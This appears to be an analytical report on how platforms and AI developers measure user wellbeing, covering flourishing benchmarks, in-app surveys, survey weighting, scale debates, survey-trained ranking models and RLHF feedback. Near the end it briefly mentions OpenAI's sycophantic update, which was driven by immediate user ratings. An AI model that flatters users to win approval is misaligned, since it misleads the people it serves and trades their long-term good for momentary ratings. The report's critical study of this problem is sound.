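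The benchmark has seven dimensions. Five come from the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. The program's director, Tyler VanderWeele, chose them because almost everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability because it helps sustain the others. Hilliard and colleagues added faith. They cited a finding by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, that people with an active church life tend to flourish more broadly.

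That finding supports treating faith as a cause of flourishing, which is also how VanderWeele regards religious community, but it doesn't show that faith is a component of flourishing for everyone. Hilliard and colleagues also argue that for many religious people, communion with God is central to what flourishing means. This argument better supports counting faith as a component, but only for those people, and the benchmark scores every model on faith.

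The scoring formula makes the choice of dimensions more important. The benchmark uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so a high score in one dimension cannot easily make up for a low score in another. Suppose one model scores 80 on six dimensions and 20 on faith, while another scores 70 on all seven. The first model has the higher ordinary average, 71.4 to 70, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 70 to about 65.6. Without the faith dimension, the first model would lead 80 to 70. Giving the seven dimensions equal weight is also a choice, and in this example it determines which model ranks first.

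Hilliard and colleagues say that their framework can achieve broad consensus across cultures and religions, but they acknowledge that its dimensions may apply differently in different cultures and leave that question outside the benchmark's scope. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the benchmark, with a revised set of 807 questions, to grade 20 models by both a general standard and a Christian one. The Christian standard treats health as stewardship of the body and money as something entrusted to people for service. Scores were about 17 points lower overall under this standard than under the general one, and 31 points lower on faith.

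Skytland and colleagues conclude that current models are not neutral but default to a secular outlook that favours individual autonomy, subjective wellbeing and therapeutic language. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that a model's score depends heavily on whose account of flourishing the graders apply. Any demanding standard that the models' developers did not aim for, whether Buddhist or strictly secular, might also lower the scores. Neither version of the benchmark observes users, so a high score shows that a model's answers fit the chosen account of flourishing but not whether people who follow those answers flourish.

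### Should a company decide what is good for its users?

The widower could reasonably say that how he mourns is none of the company's business. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own proposal. Training an assistant for wellbeing builds contested values into it, and the assistant can become coercive when it disagrees with users. Heavy-handed guidance can also provoke resistance.

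They defend their proposal by pointing out that the usual training already builds in answers to the same questions. It counts an answer as successful if the user approves at the end of the turn, largely ignores the effects on other people, and makes compliance the assistant's normal role. By training this way, the company has decided, even if nobody intended to, that soothing the widower tonight matters more than whether he has friends next year.

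This defence refutes the claim that engagement metrics are neutral, but it doesn't show that the two approaches are equally paternalistic. If a company follows the widower's ratings, he can change what he gets by rating differently, whereas disagreeing with a fixed list doesn't change the standard the company uses to score his life. But his ratings give him control only from moment to moment, and he may want something else for his life as a whole.

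A company's theory of wellbeing also doesn't determine how far it may interfere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on wellbeing points out, a person can hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. A company could believe that friendship is good for the widower and still only mention his friends' invitations once. Another company that defers to his desires in theory could pressure him every night, arguing that he would want to see his friends if he were better informed.

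Anderson and colleagues would let users opt in to a mode trained for long-term wellbeing and choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. Users could overrule it or switch back at any time. This would answer much of the objection, but Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit both.

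Letting users choose the standard also favours desire and life-satisfaction theories, which give people authority over their own good, whereas on an objective-list theory a user can choose wrongly. It also leaves open which of a user's choices should count. The widower might ask for a challenge in the morning and for comfort at midnight. Letting him switch at once favours the midnight choice, while delaying the change until the next day, as Allcott and colleagues' limit tool does, favours the morning one.

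Individual standards would also make it harder to compare two versions of a product. If one user wants to feel calmer and another wants to see more of his friends, the average of their scores has no clear meaning. The company could instead report how many users improved by their own standards, but users who chose easy ones would then look like successes.

Someone would still have to write the standards that users choose from. The Christian benchmark suggests that a company could offer standards from different traditions by keeping the questions and changing the grading rules. To write the Christian standard, Skytland and colleagues had to decide what Christians have in common, and they left denominational disputes aside. A widower who chose that standard would be relying on their judgement about how a Christian should mourn.

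## Can in-product surveys measure wellbeing?

A company can learn about its users' mood, regret, life satisfaction and loneliness only by asking them. It has to survey people who opened the app for some other reason, then infer how all its users are doing from the few who reply.

### The instruments

An item-level survey is a question about one item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time or whether a video was funny. Platforms show these questions to a small random fraction of users. Cunningham and colleagues consider this random selection an advantage over likes and reports, because those come mostly from a minority of very active users, and people can use them strategically. A survey answer can also be more specific than a click. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys may like the ceremony, the singer or her dress, and the like doesn't show which.

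A user-level survey is about a person's overall experience, state or life. The narrowest version covers a single session. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. This avoids interrupting her, but it relies on her memory and misses anyone who never comes back. Regret questions are about whether the user, looking back, would rather have done something else. They can cover one video, an evening or a month, and the answer may depend on how soon afterwards the platform asks, as with the street fights.

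Other surveys count bad experiences. Meta's Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) estimated the share of Facebook and Instagram users who had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and similar problems in the past seven days. It focused on content that broke Meta's rules. Bejar (2023), who had worked on user safety at Instagram, described a broader successor, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), in documents for the US Senate.

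Instagram ran the BEEF survey in the summer of 2021, and almost 240,000 users took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Internal slides that became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024), list the 22 issues the survey covered. Many of these, such as seeing too many ads or feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, don't involve breaking any rule. The survey asked each respondent whether five issues, chosen at random, had happened to them in the last seven days, earlier or never. It then asked about one recent experience, including how often it had happened, where in the app, which emotions the person felt and for how long.

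About half of respondents (51.6%) reported at least one issue in the past week. Each person saw only five questions, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 issues was probably much higher. None of the questions is about time spent on Instagram, so a user who wishes she spent half as long there could answer no to every one.

Researchers outside the platforms run similar surveys. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, follows a nationally representative panel of 1,965 people. It asks each platform's users whether, in the past 28 days, they experienced something there that affected them negatively, saw content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt a meaningful connection with others. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that in the wave that ended in January 2025,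 33% of X's users had seen something they considered bad for the world, and 50.9% of YouTube's users had learned something useful.

Life-satisfaction scales are the broadest instruments. Some consist of a single question, while the Satisfaction With Life Scale combines five statements.

### Validity and reliability

A measure is valid if it captures what it claims to capture, and reliable if it gives the same result when nothing has changed. A survey question can be reliable without being valid. If a viewer with an eating disorder says today and again next month that every diet video was worth her time, her answers are reliable, but they are not a valid measure of how she is doing.

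To check reliability, researchers ask the same people the same question twice and correlate the answers. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) pooled studies of life satisfaction and found correlations of around 0.5 over one year for single questions, and as high as 0.7 for scales with several questions. Scales are more reliable because errors on different questions partly cancel out.

However, part of the change over a year is real. If errors are random, the correlation between the two answers equals the question's reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's true states on the two occasions. A reliability of 0.7 and a true correlation of 0.71 would produce the observed 0.5. Lucas and Donnellan (2011), in *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, point out that the usual methods underestimate reliability because they treat real short-term changes, such as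 a good month, as measurement error. The paper uses panel studies from four nations to separate these changes from error.

Low reliability matters less to a company, which can average many people's answers, than to a doctor, who has to assess one patient. If random error typically shifts an answer by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, one answer is a poor measure of one person's wellbeing, but the random error in the average of 10,000 answers is typically only 0.015 points. Random error also makes effects look smaller when they are expressed in standard deviations, because it increases the spread of the answers. With a reliability of 0.5, a real improvement of 0.05 standard deviations shows up as about 0.035. A company can compensate by surveying more people, but this doesn't fix low validity. If a question about life satisfaction mostly picks up passing moods, the average will still mostly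 reflect those moods, however many people answer.

Validity is also harder to check, since nobody has a direct measure of wellbeing to compare the answers with. Platforms often compare them with measures they already trust. When Facebook asked whether a comment was high or low quality, the answers correlated with its measures of bullying. But several platforms said at the workshop behind the review by Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings until the answers correlated with their existing quality metrics. According to the review, a company can use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way are poor evidence that users share the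 company's idea of quality.

### Who answers

Suppose a platform has a million users and half of them are satisfied. It shows everyone a one-question survey, which 4% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users answer. The platform receives 20,000 satisfied answers and 10,000 dissatisfied ones, so it reports that 67% of its users are satisfied. Surveying ten times as many users at the same response rates would reduce random error but still produce a figure of about 67%.

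The standard correction weights each answer by one divided by the probability that such a person responds. A satisfied answer gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25 and a dissatisfied one gets 1/0.02 = 50. The weighted totals are 20,000 × 25 = 500,000 satisfied and 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 dissatisfied, which gives the correct estimate of 50% satisfied.

In practice the platform doesn't know these probabilities, because it learns whether people are satisfied only if they answer. It has to estimate the chance of a response from facts it has about everyone, such as how often they use the app. The table shows a case where this works.

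| Users | Number | Share satisfied | Response rate | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 500,000 | 75% | 5% | 18,750 | 6,250 | 20 |
| Occasional | 500,000 | 25% | 1% | 1,250 | 3,750 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50% | 3% | 20,000 | 10,000 | |

The weighted number of satisfied users is 18,750 × 20 + 1,250 × 100 = 500,000, which is again half. The weighting works because satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to answer within each group, whether daily or occasional users.

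Now suppose that half of the daily users and half of the occasional users are satisfied, and that in both groups satisfied people answer at 4% and dissatisfied people at 2%. The platform again receives 20,000 satisfied and 10,000 dissatisfied answers. Both groups respond at 3%, so every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 67%. The equal response rates might reassure the platform, even though satisfaction affects who responds. Without any assumption about the 970,000 users who didn't answer, the platform can conclude only that between 2% and 99% of users are satisfied.

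The platform could learn more by contacting a random sample of the users who didn't answer, perhaps paying them to reply. In this example, 49.5% of them are satisfied, and combining that figure with the original answers gives 50%. But this works only if most of the sample replies. The follow-up also leaves out people who have quit. According to Motyl, X lost more than a quarter of its monthly adult users in the United States between March 2023 and January 2025. If the unhappiest users leave first, the average satisfaction of the remaining users rises, and weighting cannot correct for people who have no chance of seeing the question.

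Comparisons between two versions of a product are safer, but only if the version doesn't affect who answers. If the satisfied share rises from 50% to 52%, and satisfied users still respond at a rate of 4% and dissatisfied users at 2%, the reported share rises from 66.7% to 68.4%, which is close to the true gain. But if a redesign satisfies nobody new and annoys dissatisfied users into skipping the survey, so that their response rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, the reported share rises to 69%, which is more than it rose when satisfaction actually improved.

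People can also drop out partway through a survey. Only 67.5% of BEEF respondents reached the last question, which asked their age. Users with a recent bad experience had to answer follow-up questions first, while the others went straight to the age question. The results by age may therefore underrepresent people who had bad experiences. In those results, 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds reported at least one issue, compared with 31.2% of people aged 45 and over.

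### What the answers depend on

Small changes in wording can change the answers. Workshop participants often found large differences between answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and answers to a question about whether the post would make people angry. Researchers have long used the indirect form because people are more candid about others than about themselves. However, a user may also believe that a post will anger other people but not her, so the two questions don't measure quite the same thing.

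Because answers bunch at 4 and 5, some companies have changed the scale. YouTube once offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of these are favourable, which helps separate pleasant videos from memorable ones. But viewers have only "not good" for both dull and distressing videos, and that distinction matters more to a company worried about harm.

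Earlier questions can influence an answer too. The General Social Survey has asked people in the United States about their happiness in the same words since 1972, but the order of its questions has changed. Bond and Lang (2018) note in the data appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that in most years the happiness question followed one about the respondent's marriage. They relied on data that other researchers had adjusted using experiments on question order. In an app, what the user has just watched can influence the answer in the same way.

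Passing moods also affect how people answer. If prompts appear at random moments, good and bad moods mostly cancel out in the average, though the average covers only moments when people have the app open. A redesign can still bias the comparison by changing when people use the app. If it shifts use from the afternoon to midnight, people with the redesign will answer when they are more tired than the comparison group, and may report lower satisfaction even if their lives are otherwise the same.

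Survey questions about the past depend on memory. Someone who opens an app forty times a day for a minute or two can't easily add up her use, so she will probably guess if asked how many hours a day she uses it. Instagram instead took time spent and number of sessions from its own logs and linked them to the BEEF answers. It had no logs of how people felt, so it asked them to recall the past week. People forget less over a week than over the 28 days the Neely index uses, but fewer of them will have anything to report. Instagram also asked how many times an issue had occurred and counted "10+" as ten, so someone who had seen a hundred insults that week counted the same as someone who had seen ten.

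### Can a company average the answers?

Averaging survey scores assumes that the step from 3 to 4 on a scale is equal to the step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that answers to happiness questions only rank happiness levels, and that a ranking is usually not enough to determine which of two groups is happier on average.

| Version | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean if coded 0, 1, 2 | Mean if coded 0, 2, 3 |
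|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| New | 10% | 75% | 15% | 1.05 | 1.95 |

The old version is ahead if the steps between answers are equal, but the new version is ahead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 1.5 times as large as the next one. The size of the steps can't be determined from the answers.

Bond and Lang add that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Analysts often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, within each group. Suppose that, on this assumption, the old version has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new one a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The data fit equally well if true happiness is a stretched version of this scale, in which a score h becomes e^(ch) for some positive number c. The mean is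 then:

Mean happiness = exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on the original scale. Stretching the top of the scale favours the more varied group, because it has more people there. The two means are equal when c = 2(0.6 − 0.5)/(1.2² − 1²), or about 0.45, and the new version has the higher mean for any larger c. This stretch is fairly mild, since it would put average happiness at about the 60th percentile, whereas average income in the United States is at the 74th. The ranking holds under every such change only if the standard deviations are exactly equal. Bond and Lang reversed nine well-known findings this way, including findings on marriage, disability and national income. Wherever the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups use the scale in the same way, and they rejected that hypothesis every time.

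Several economists have replied that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, show that recoding the answers can reverse a result only if the effect is mixed, as in the table, where the new version has fewer people at both the bottom and the top. If it had 10% at the bottom and 35% at the top, it would be ahead however the answers were coded. In German data, Kaiser and Vendrik found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables. They consider reversals highly speculative when they rely on differences among people who gave the same answer. *A Happy Probability*, a 2024 working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, similarly holds that the useful question is how close the scales come to having equal steps,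 and allows that they may fall short by an amount too small to matter.

The most extensive evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They measure how unequal a scale's steps are with a number C, the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest standard deviation possible on that scale. C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. The reversal in the table requires a C above 0.2. In their experiments, people departed only slightly from equal steps. They then reanalysed wellbeing papers from leading economics journals and found that plausible departures could reverse about 25% of the results, compared with about 60% if departures could be any size. Highly significant results mostly held up, but those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile. Comparisons of size, such as how much income would make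 up for losing a job, were also fragile.

These replies weaken Bond and Lang's conclusion but don't overturn it, since a one-in-four risk of reversal is not small. The risk is lower for natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who is affected. That is encouraging for A/B tests. A company that finds a small average gain should still check whether the shares of answers at both ends of the scale moved in the right direction. It could also compare medians, because changing the steps doesn't change how two medians rank. But when most answers are fours and fives, both versions will usually have the same median.

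All of this assumes that people use the scale in the same way. Fabian et al. (2024) distinguish differences between people from changes in how one person uses the scale over time. In an A/B test, random assignment spreads generous and harsh raters roughly evenly across both versions, so differences between people do little to bias the comparison. But random assignment doesn't help if the product changes the standard a person applies. A feed full of other people's holidays might lower a user's rating of her own life because she now expects more of it. It is hard to tell this apart from her life getting worse using a survey, and under the life-satisfaction theory of wellbeing, the two may be the same.

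### What platforms have learned from their own surveys

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used item-level surveys. Several companies train models on the answers to predict how users who weren't surveyed would have responded. One platform reported that the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers was typically about 0.2, though it could be higher in some cases.

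Suppose users find half of all videos worth their time, and a model sorts the videos into a better half and a worse half. With a correlation of 0.2, users would find 60% of the better half worth their time and 40% of the worse half. That difference is useful across thousands of videos, but the model is still a poor guide to any single video. Several platforms also found that the same model did better on some topics than on others (the example given was cats and politics), and better for some users than for others.

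The participants had more trouble with broad questions, and one platform summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". Changes to ranking often shifted reports of particular experiences, such as seeing nudity. They seldom detectably changed satisfaction with the platform, and they typically moved general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which only very large experiments can detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new emphasis on posts that start conversations, and found no difference in general wellbeing from a six-month holdout group. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but wellbeing did not measurably change.

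In the BEEF survey, ordinary users reported fewer disturbing violent images and less difficulty posting than a holdout group did, but more worries about how Instagram uses their data. A single wellbeing score might have hidden all three differences. In a university news release by Paul (2019), Bond also prefers several measures and calls a single summary score "a really seductive thing".

The null results on general wellbeing may mean that a change in ranking does little to a person's life, which also includes work, health and family. Or the effects may be real but too small, too slow or too concentrated in a few people to show up in an average over some months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. Either way, a company can use surveys to learn whether people encounter less bullying, but rarely whether an ordinary product change improved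 their lives.

### Checking the answers from outside

A company that writes the questions, chooses when to ask them and keeps the results can easily fool itself or others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes an outside check. It recommends that platforms serve users' considered, forward-looking preferences, and it treats regret and a felt loss of self-control as signs of failure. If meaningful numbers of users report either one, the design conflicts with what they want in the long run. Outsiders could survey users about regret to test a platform's claim that it optimizes for long-term value.

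Outside researchers have no reason to pick a flattering question. They can ask users of every platform the same question, as the Neely Center does, and they can reach people who have quit. Their results still depend on who agrees to answer and what people remember. They also can't assign users to platforms at random, so if X's users report more regret than Pinterest's, the cause may be who uses each platform or what news they follow. To isolate the effect of a design, researchers would need the company to include their questions in its own experiments.

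The proposal also leaves open how many regretful users are too many. Some regret is normal after any leisure activity, and a platform could reduce regret by discouraging reflection. Because the institute's standard rests on a desire theory of wellbeing, a low regret score would not rule out harm to users who regret nothing, such as the viewer of diet videos.

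## How does a survey answer become a ranking or training signal?

A company can also use survey answers to decide what people see. To rank a user's next hundred videos, it needs an answer for each one, but she has probably never rated any of them. Companies therefore train a model to predict her answers and add the predictions to the value function.

The model has very few survey answers to learn from. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, so a billion views produce fewer than 100,000 answers.

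### From a few answers to a score for every video

The company first chooses which video views to follow with a survey. Kuaishou asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so its surveys don't cover videos that viewers skip at once. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, sampled from all recommended videos, including skipped ones.

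Next, the company corrects for who answers, usually by giving more weight in training to answers from people who seldom respond. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that response rates and ratings were positively correlated on a large platform. They trained one network to predict both whether a user would answer and how satisfied the user would be. They then weighted each answer by one divided by the predicted chance that the user would answer. This made the predictions more accurate for groups that seldom respond, without making them less accurate for other groups. The weighting cannot fix the problem from the previous section, where satisfaction determines who answers within each group.

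Most companies then reduce the answers to yes or no. Bakhshi and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as yes and 1 and 2 as no, and dropped the 3s because including them made the model worse at telling the two apart. Their model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's describe the user and the video, and include probabilities the platform already predicts, such as the chance of a like. Training fits b and the w's to the survey answers.

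In the example of the street fights and the bicycle lesson, the platform predicted that the user would finish the fights with probability 0.80 and like them with probability 0.05. For the lesson, the figures were 0.50 and 0.10. Suppose that training on survey answers gives z = 0.8 − 4 × P(finish) + 20 × P(like). Then z is −1.4 for the fights and 0.8 for the lesson, so the predicted chances of a yes are 0.20 and 0.69. The value function becomes:

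Score = P(finish) + 2 × P(like) − 5 × P(see less) + w × P(yes)

| Video | Score without the survey term | P(yes) | Score with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street fights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Bicycle lesson | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.06 |

The survey model in this example uses no information about the user that the platform didn't already have. The survey answers showed only that liking a video is a better sign of a yes than finishing it. If two viewers behave identically but only one regrets watching, the model will make the same prediction for both.

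Bakhshi and colleagues used a more cautious rule. They added a fixed bonus to a video's score if the predicted probability of a yes was above 0.76. If the probability was below 0.38, they subtracted a penalty equal to the shortfall times a constant β between 0 and 1. In the example, this rule would give the lesson no bonus and subtract 0.18β from the fights' score. The fights lead by 0.15, so they would still rank first unless β exceeded about 0.83.

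The same method works for bad experiences if the weight is negative. *USM* (2024) describes a model that predicts whether users would call a video inappropriate. After a platform launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

Kuaishou trains the ranking model itself on the answers. Mixed in with ordinary training data, so few answers would have almost no influence, so Li and colleagues gave them a separate part of the network and their own terms in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

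Total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The survey loss trains the separate part to rank videos that users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. The alignment loss moves the main ranking closer to that order. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the product, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

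Li and colleagues support the validity of the survey question by showing that people who say they are satisfied with a video also engage with it more than they usually do. But the survey is useful only where answers and behaviour disagree, and this check cannot show which is right in those cases.

### Meta's User True Interest Survey

In January 2026, Meta described one such model, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which it uses for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day, users in randomly chosen viewing sessions see one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then converts them to yes or no. It uses them to train a small model whose inputs are the main ranking model's predictions and new features of users and videos.

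Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used to guess people's interests. Precision, the share of videos flagged as a match that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that were flagged, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. If these figures all come from the same answers, about 39% of the videos were true matches. For every 1,000 videos, that gives:

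| Method | Flagged as a match | Correct | Wrong | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 369 | 178 | 191 | 215 |
| UTIS model | 411 | 260 | 151 | 133 |

On these numbers, the old rule was slightly less accurate than assuming that no video matches, which would have been right 61% of the time. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it flags don't match the user's interests.

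The final value function uses the model's prediction to give promising videos a modest boost and demote poor matches. Meta also uses the prediction earlier, when the system gathers candidates, because the final stage can only reorder the videos it receives.

In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta's announcement gives no margins of error. If these changes are relative and about 39% of ratings were high to begin with, the share of high ratings rose by about two percentage points.

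The ratings suggest that people saw more videos that matched their interests, but they don't measure whether people were better off. The viewer with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that diet videos match her interests perfectly, and the model would then recommend more of them to her. Meta also judged the model partly by retention. It describes repeat visits as a goal and reports that every use of the model improved its top-level retention metric. Because ratings, engagement and retention all rose, the tests don't show what Meta would do with a survey term that raised ratings but reduced visits.

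### YouTube's predicted satisfaction

A YouTube spokeswoman said that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction" (Fortune, 2019). YouTube explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It trains a model on some of the answers to predict the ratings of viewers who weren't asked, and uses the rest to test the model.

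An evening of three-star videos counts the same as an evening the viewer regrets, since the cutoff excludes both from valued watchtime. YouTube also overrules the ratings in some cases. It says a viewer may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that it doesn't want to recommend them.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how YouTube replaced a ranking formula that it had tuned by automated search. The new system estimates each video's "lift", which is the total satisfaction to expect from now on if the user clicks on it, minus what to expect if she leaves the page without clicking. It then ranks videos by:

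Score = P(click)/(P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

The probabilities of clicking and leaving both apply to the moment when the user looks at the video. Suppose the fights have a 0.3 probability of a click, a 0.1 probability of the user leaving, and a lift of 0.4. The lesson has a probability of 0.2 for each and a lift of 0.8. The fights score 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.30 and the lesson scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.40, so the lesson ranks first even though fewer people click on it. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a version that included the probability of leaving raised it by another 0.66%.

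"Long-term" has a narrow meaning here, because the system learns from what users did over the past few days and can't learn from effects that take months to appear. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing despite its talk of satisfaction. Gains in YouTube's own satisfaction metric don't settle that dispute, because they don't show how much weight YouTube gives that metric relative to its other goals.

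### A question that predicts return visits

Bakhshi and colleagues wanted a survey question that would predict retention. After a recommended video, they asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and asked separate samples of users whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time.

They then built a model to predict whether each person would come back the next day, using the person's history, activity that day and other facts. It was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the survey answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests gave 78.2%, and adding the "worth your time" answer left it at 78.0%. Neither of these two answers produced a statistically significant gain.

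A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop "worth your time" and keep the question about returning, which asks people to forecast their own behaviour. A user who expects to be back tomorrow for more street fights but wishes she could stop would answer "very likely" if she were truthful. The model would count that as a yes and could boost similar videos.

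In a 14-day A/B test, the survey term raised sessions per user by 0.030% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%), or about one extra session in 3,300. Complaints fell by much more, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" clicks down 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks cannot establish an effect on longer-term value to users.

### When the outcome arrives weeks later

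Someone who learns to repair bicycles from a recommended video may be happier for it three months later. By then she will have seen thousands of other videos, and perhaps changed jobs. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each earlier recommendation contributed to a later outcome.

Experiments solve part of this problem. Suppose a new feed shows people 50 more lessons over two months, and each lesson raises life satisfaction by 0.001 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Together, the extra lessons raise it by 0.05 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an A/B test needs about 25,000 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Detecting the effect of one lesson would require about 63 million in each group. The company can therefore learn whether the new feed is better, but not which lessons to show more often.

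Even return visits, which companies can count for everyone, are hard to attribute to specific recommendations. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studied a Google platform with billions of users. Of 2 million people who started as infrequent visitors, only 2.3% were frequent visitors five months later. In a longer analysis, the change from infrequent to frequent visitor took a median of 14 weeks.

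"Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems" (Wang et al., 2022) uses early behaviours to predict whether people will visit a platform more often, which is how it defines better long-term experience. The researchers identified these behaviours, called surrogates, by comparing infrequent users who became frequent visitors with those who didn't. One was watching or reading about a wider range of topics. They then rewarded a reinforcement learning recommender for encouraging such behaviours, and long-term experience improved in live experiments.

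The live experiments matter because the first comparison could mislead. A new hobby may lead someone to both explore more topics and visit more often, so showing other people more topics might not make them visit more.

Netflix also relies on proxies. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a recommendation model at Netflix, explains that true long-term metrics are too noisy and delayed to train on directly. Other models instead estimate, from past data, how strongly each kind of engagement goes with long-term outcomes. Their estimates serve as weights in training:

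Loss = −Σ rᵢ × log pᵢ

In this simplified form, pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to an item the member engaged with, and rᵢ is the estimated long-term value of that engagement. A choice with a value of 2 has four times the weight in training of one with a value of 0.5. This weighting is meant to stop the model from favouring, for example, binge-watching over discovery. Netflix (2024) calls the search for better proxies "reward engineering". Staff form a hypothesis, define a new proxy, train a new recommender on it and run an A/B test.

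A system can also revise its prediction as evidence arrives. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system for recommending recently released shows that predicts from early signs how much people will use a show over 60 days, then updates the prediction as days pass. It produced 7% more days of use per recommendation displayed than the previous algorithm. Slightly fewer people discovered a new show, so a team that judged by first plays would have rejected the new algorithm.

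These are proxies for later use of the product, which is not always a sign of satisfaction, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out. Chaining proxies makes the problem worse. If a behaviour correlates at 0.5 with return visits, and return visits correlate at 0.5 with wellbeing, the correlation between the behaviour and wellbeing could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

### Training assistants on ratings

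AI developers use a similar pipeline. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. It gives each reply a score r, and in the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.4, the model predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. These scores serve as a reward signal in training. Like the survey prediction model in a feed, the reward model supplies a rating for every reply that nobody rated. Ratings can also come from users. Park, Yuan and colleagues collected feedback inside Amazon's assistant Alexa for *Large Scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* because paid annotation was hard to scale.

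A user's rating of a reply arrives within seconds, but personal advice may take weeks to have an effect. Anderson and colleagues argue that as the time horizon grows, useful feedback becomes sparse and noisy, so training comes to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. If the widower's chatbot suggests that he call a friend, he may give the reply a thumbs-down that night and enjoy dinner with the friend three weeks later, but only the thumbs-down reaches the training data. OpenAI's sycophantic update used this kind of immediate signal.

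One remedy is to reward whole conversations and give earlier replies some of the credit. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a later reward by a discount factor γ for each step between it and the action. With γ = 0.9, a good rating after the tenth reply gives the first reply 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the credit. This can work when the outcome falls within the conversation. But if the widower gets 20 replies a night, the dinner comes 420 replies after the suggestion. The suggestion then gets practically no credit with γ = 0.9 and about 1.5% with γ = 0.99. Hundreds of later replies that had nothing to do with the dinner get more credit than the suggestion does.

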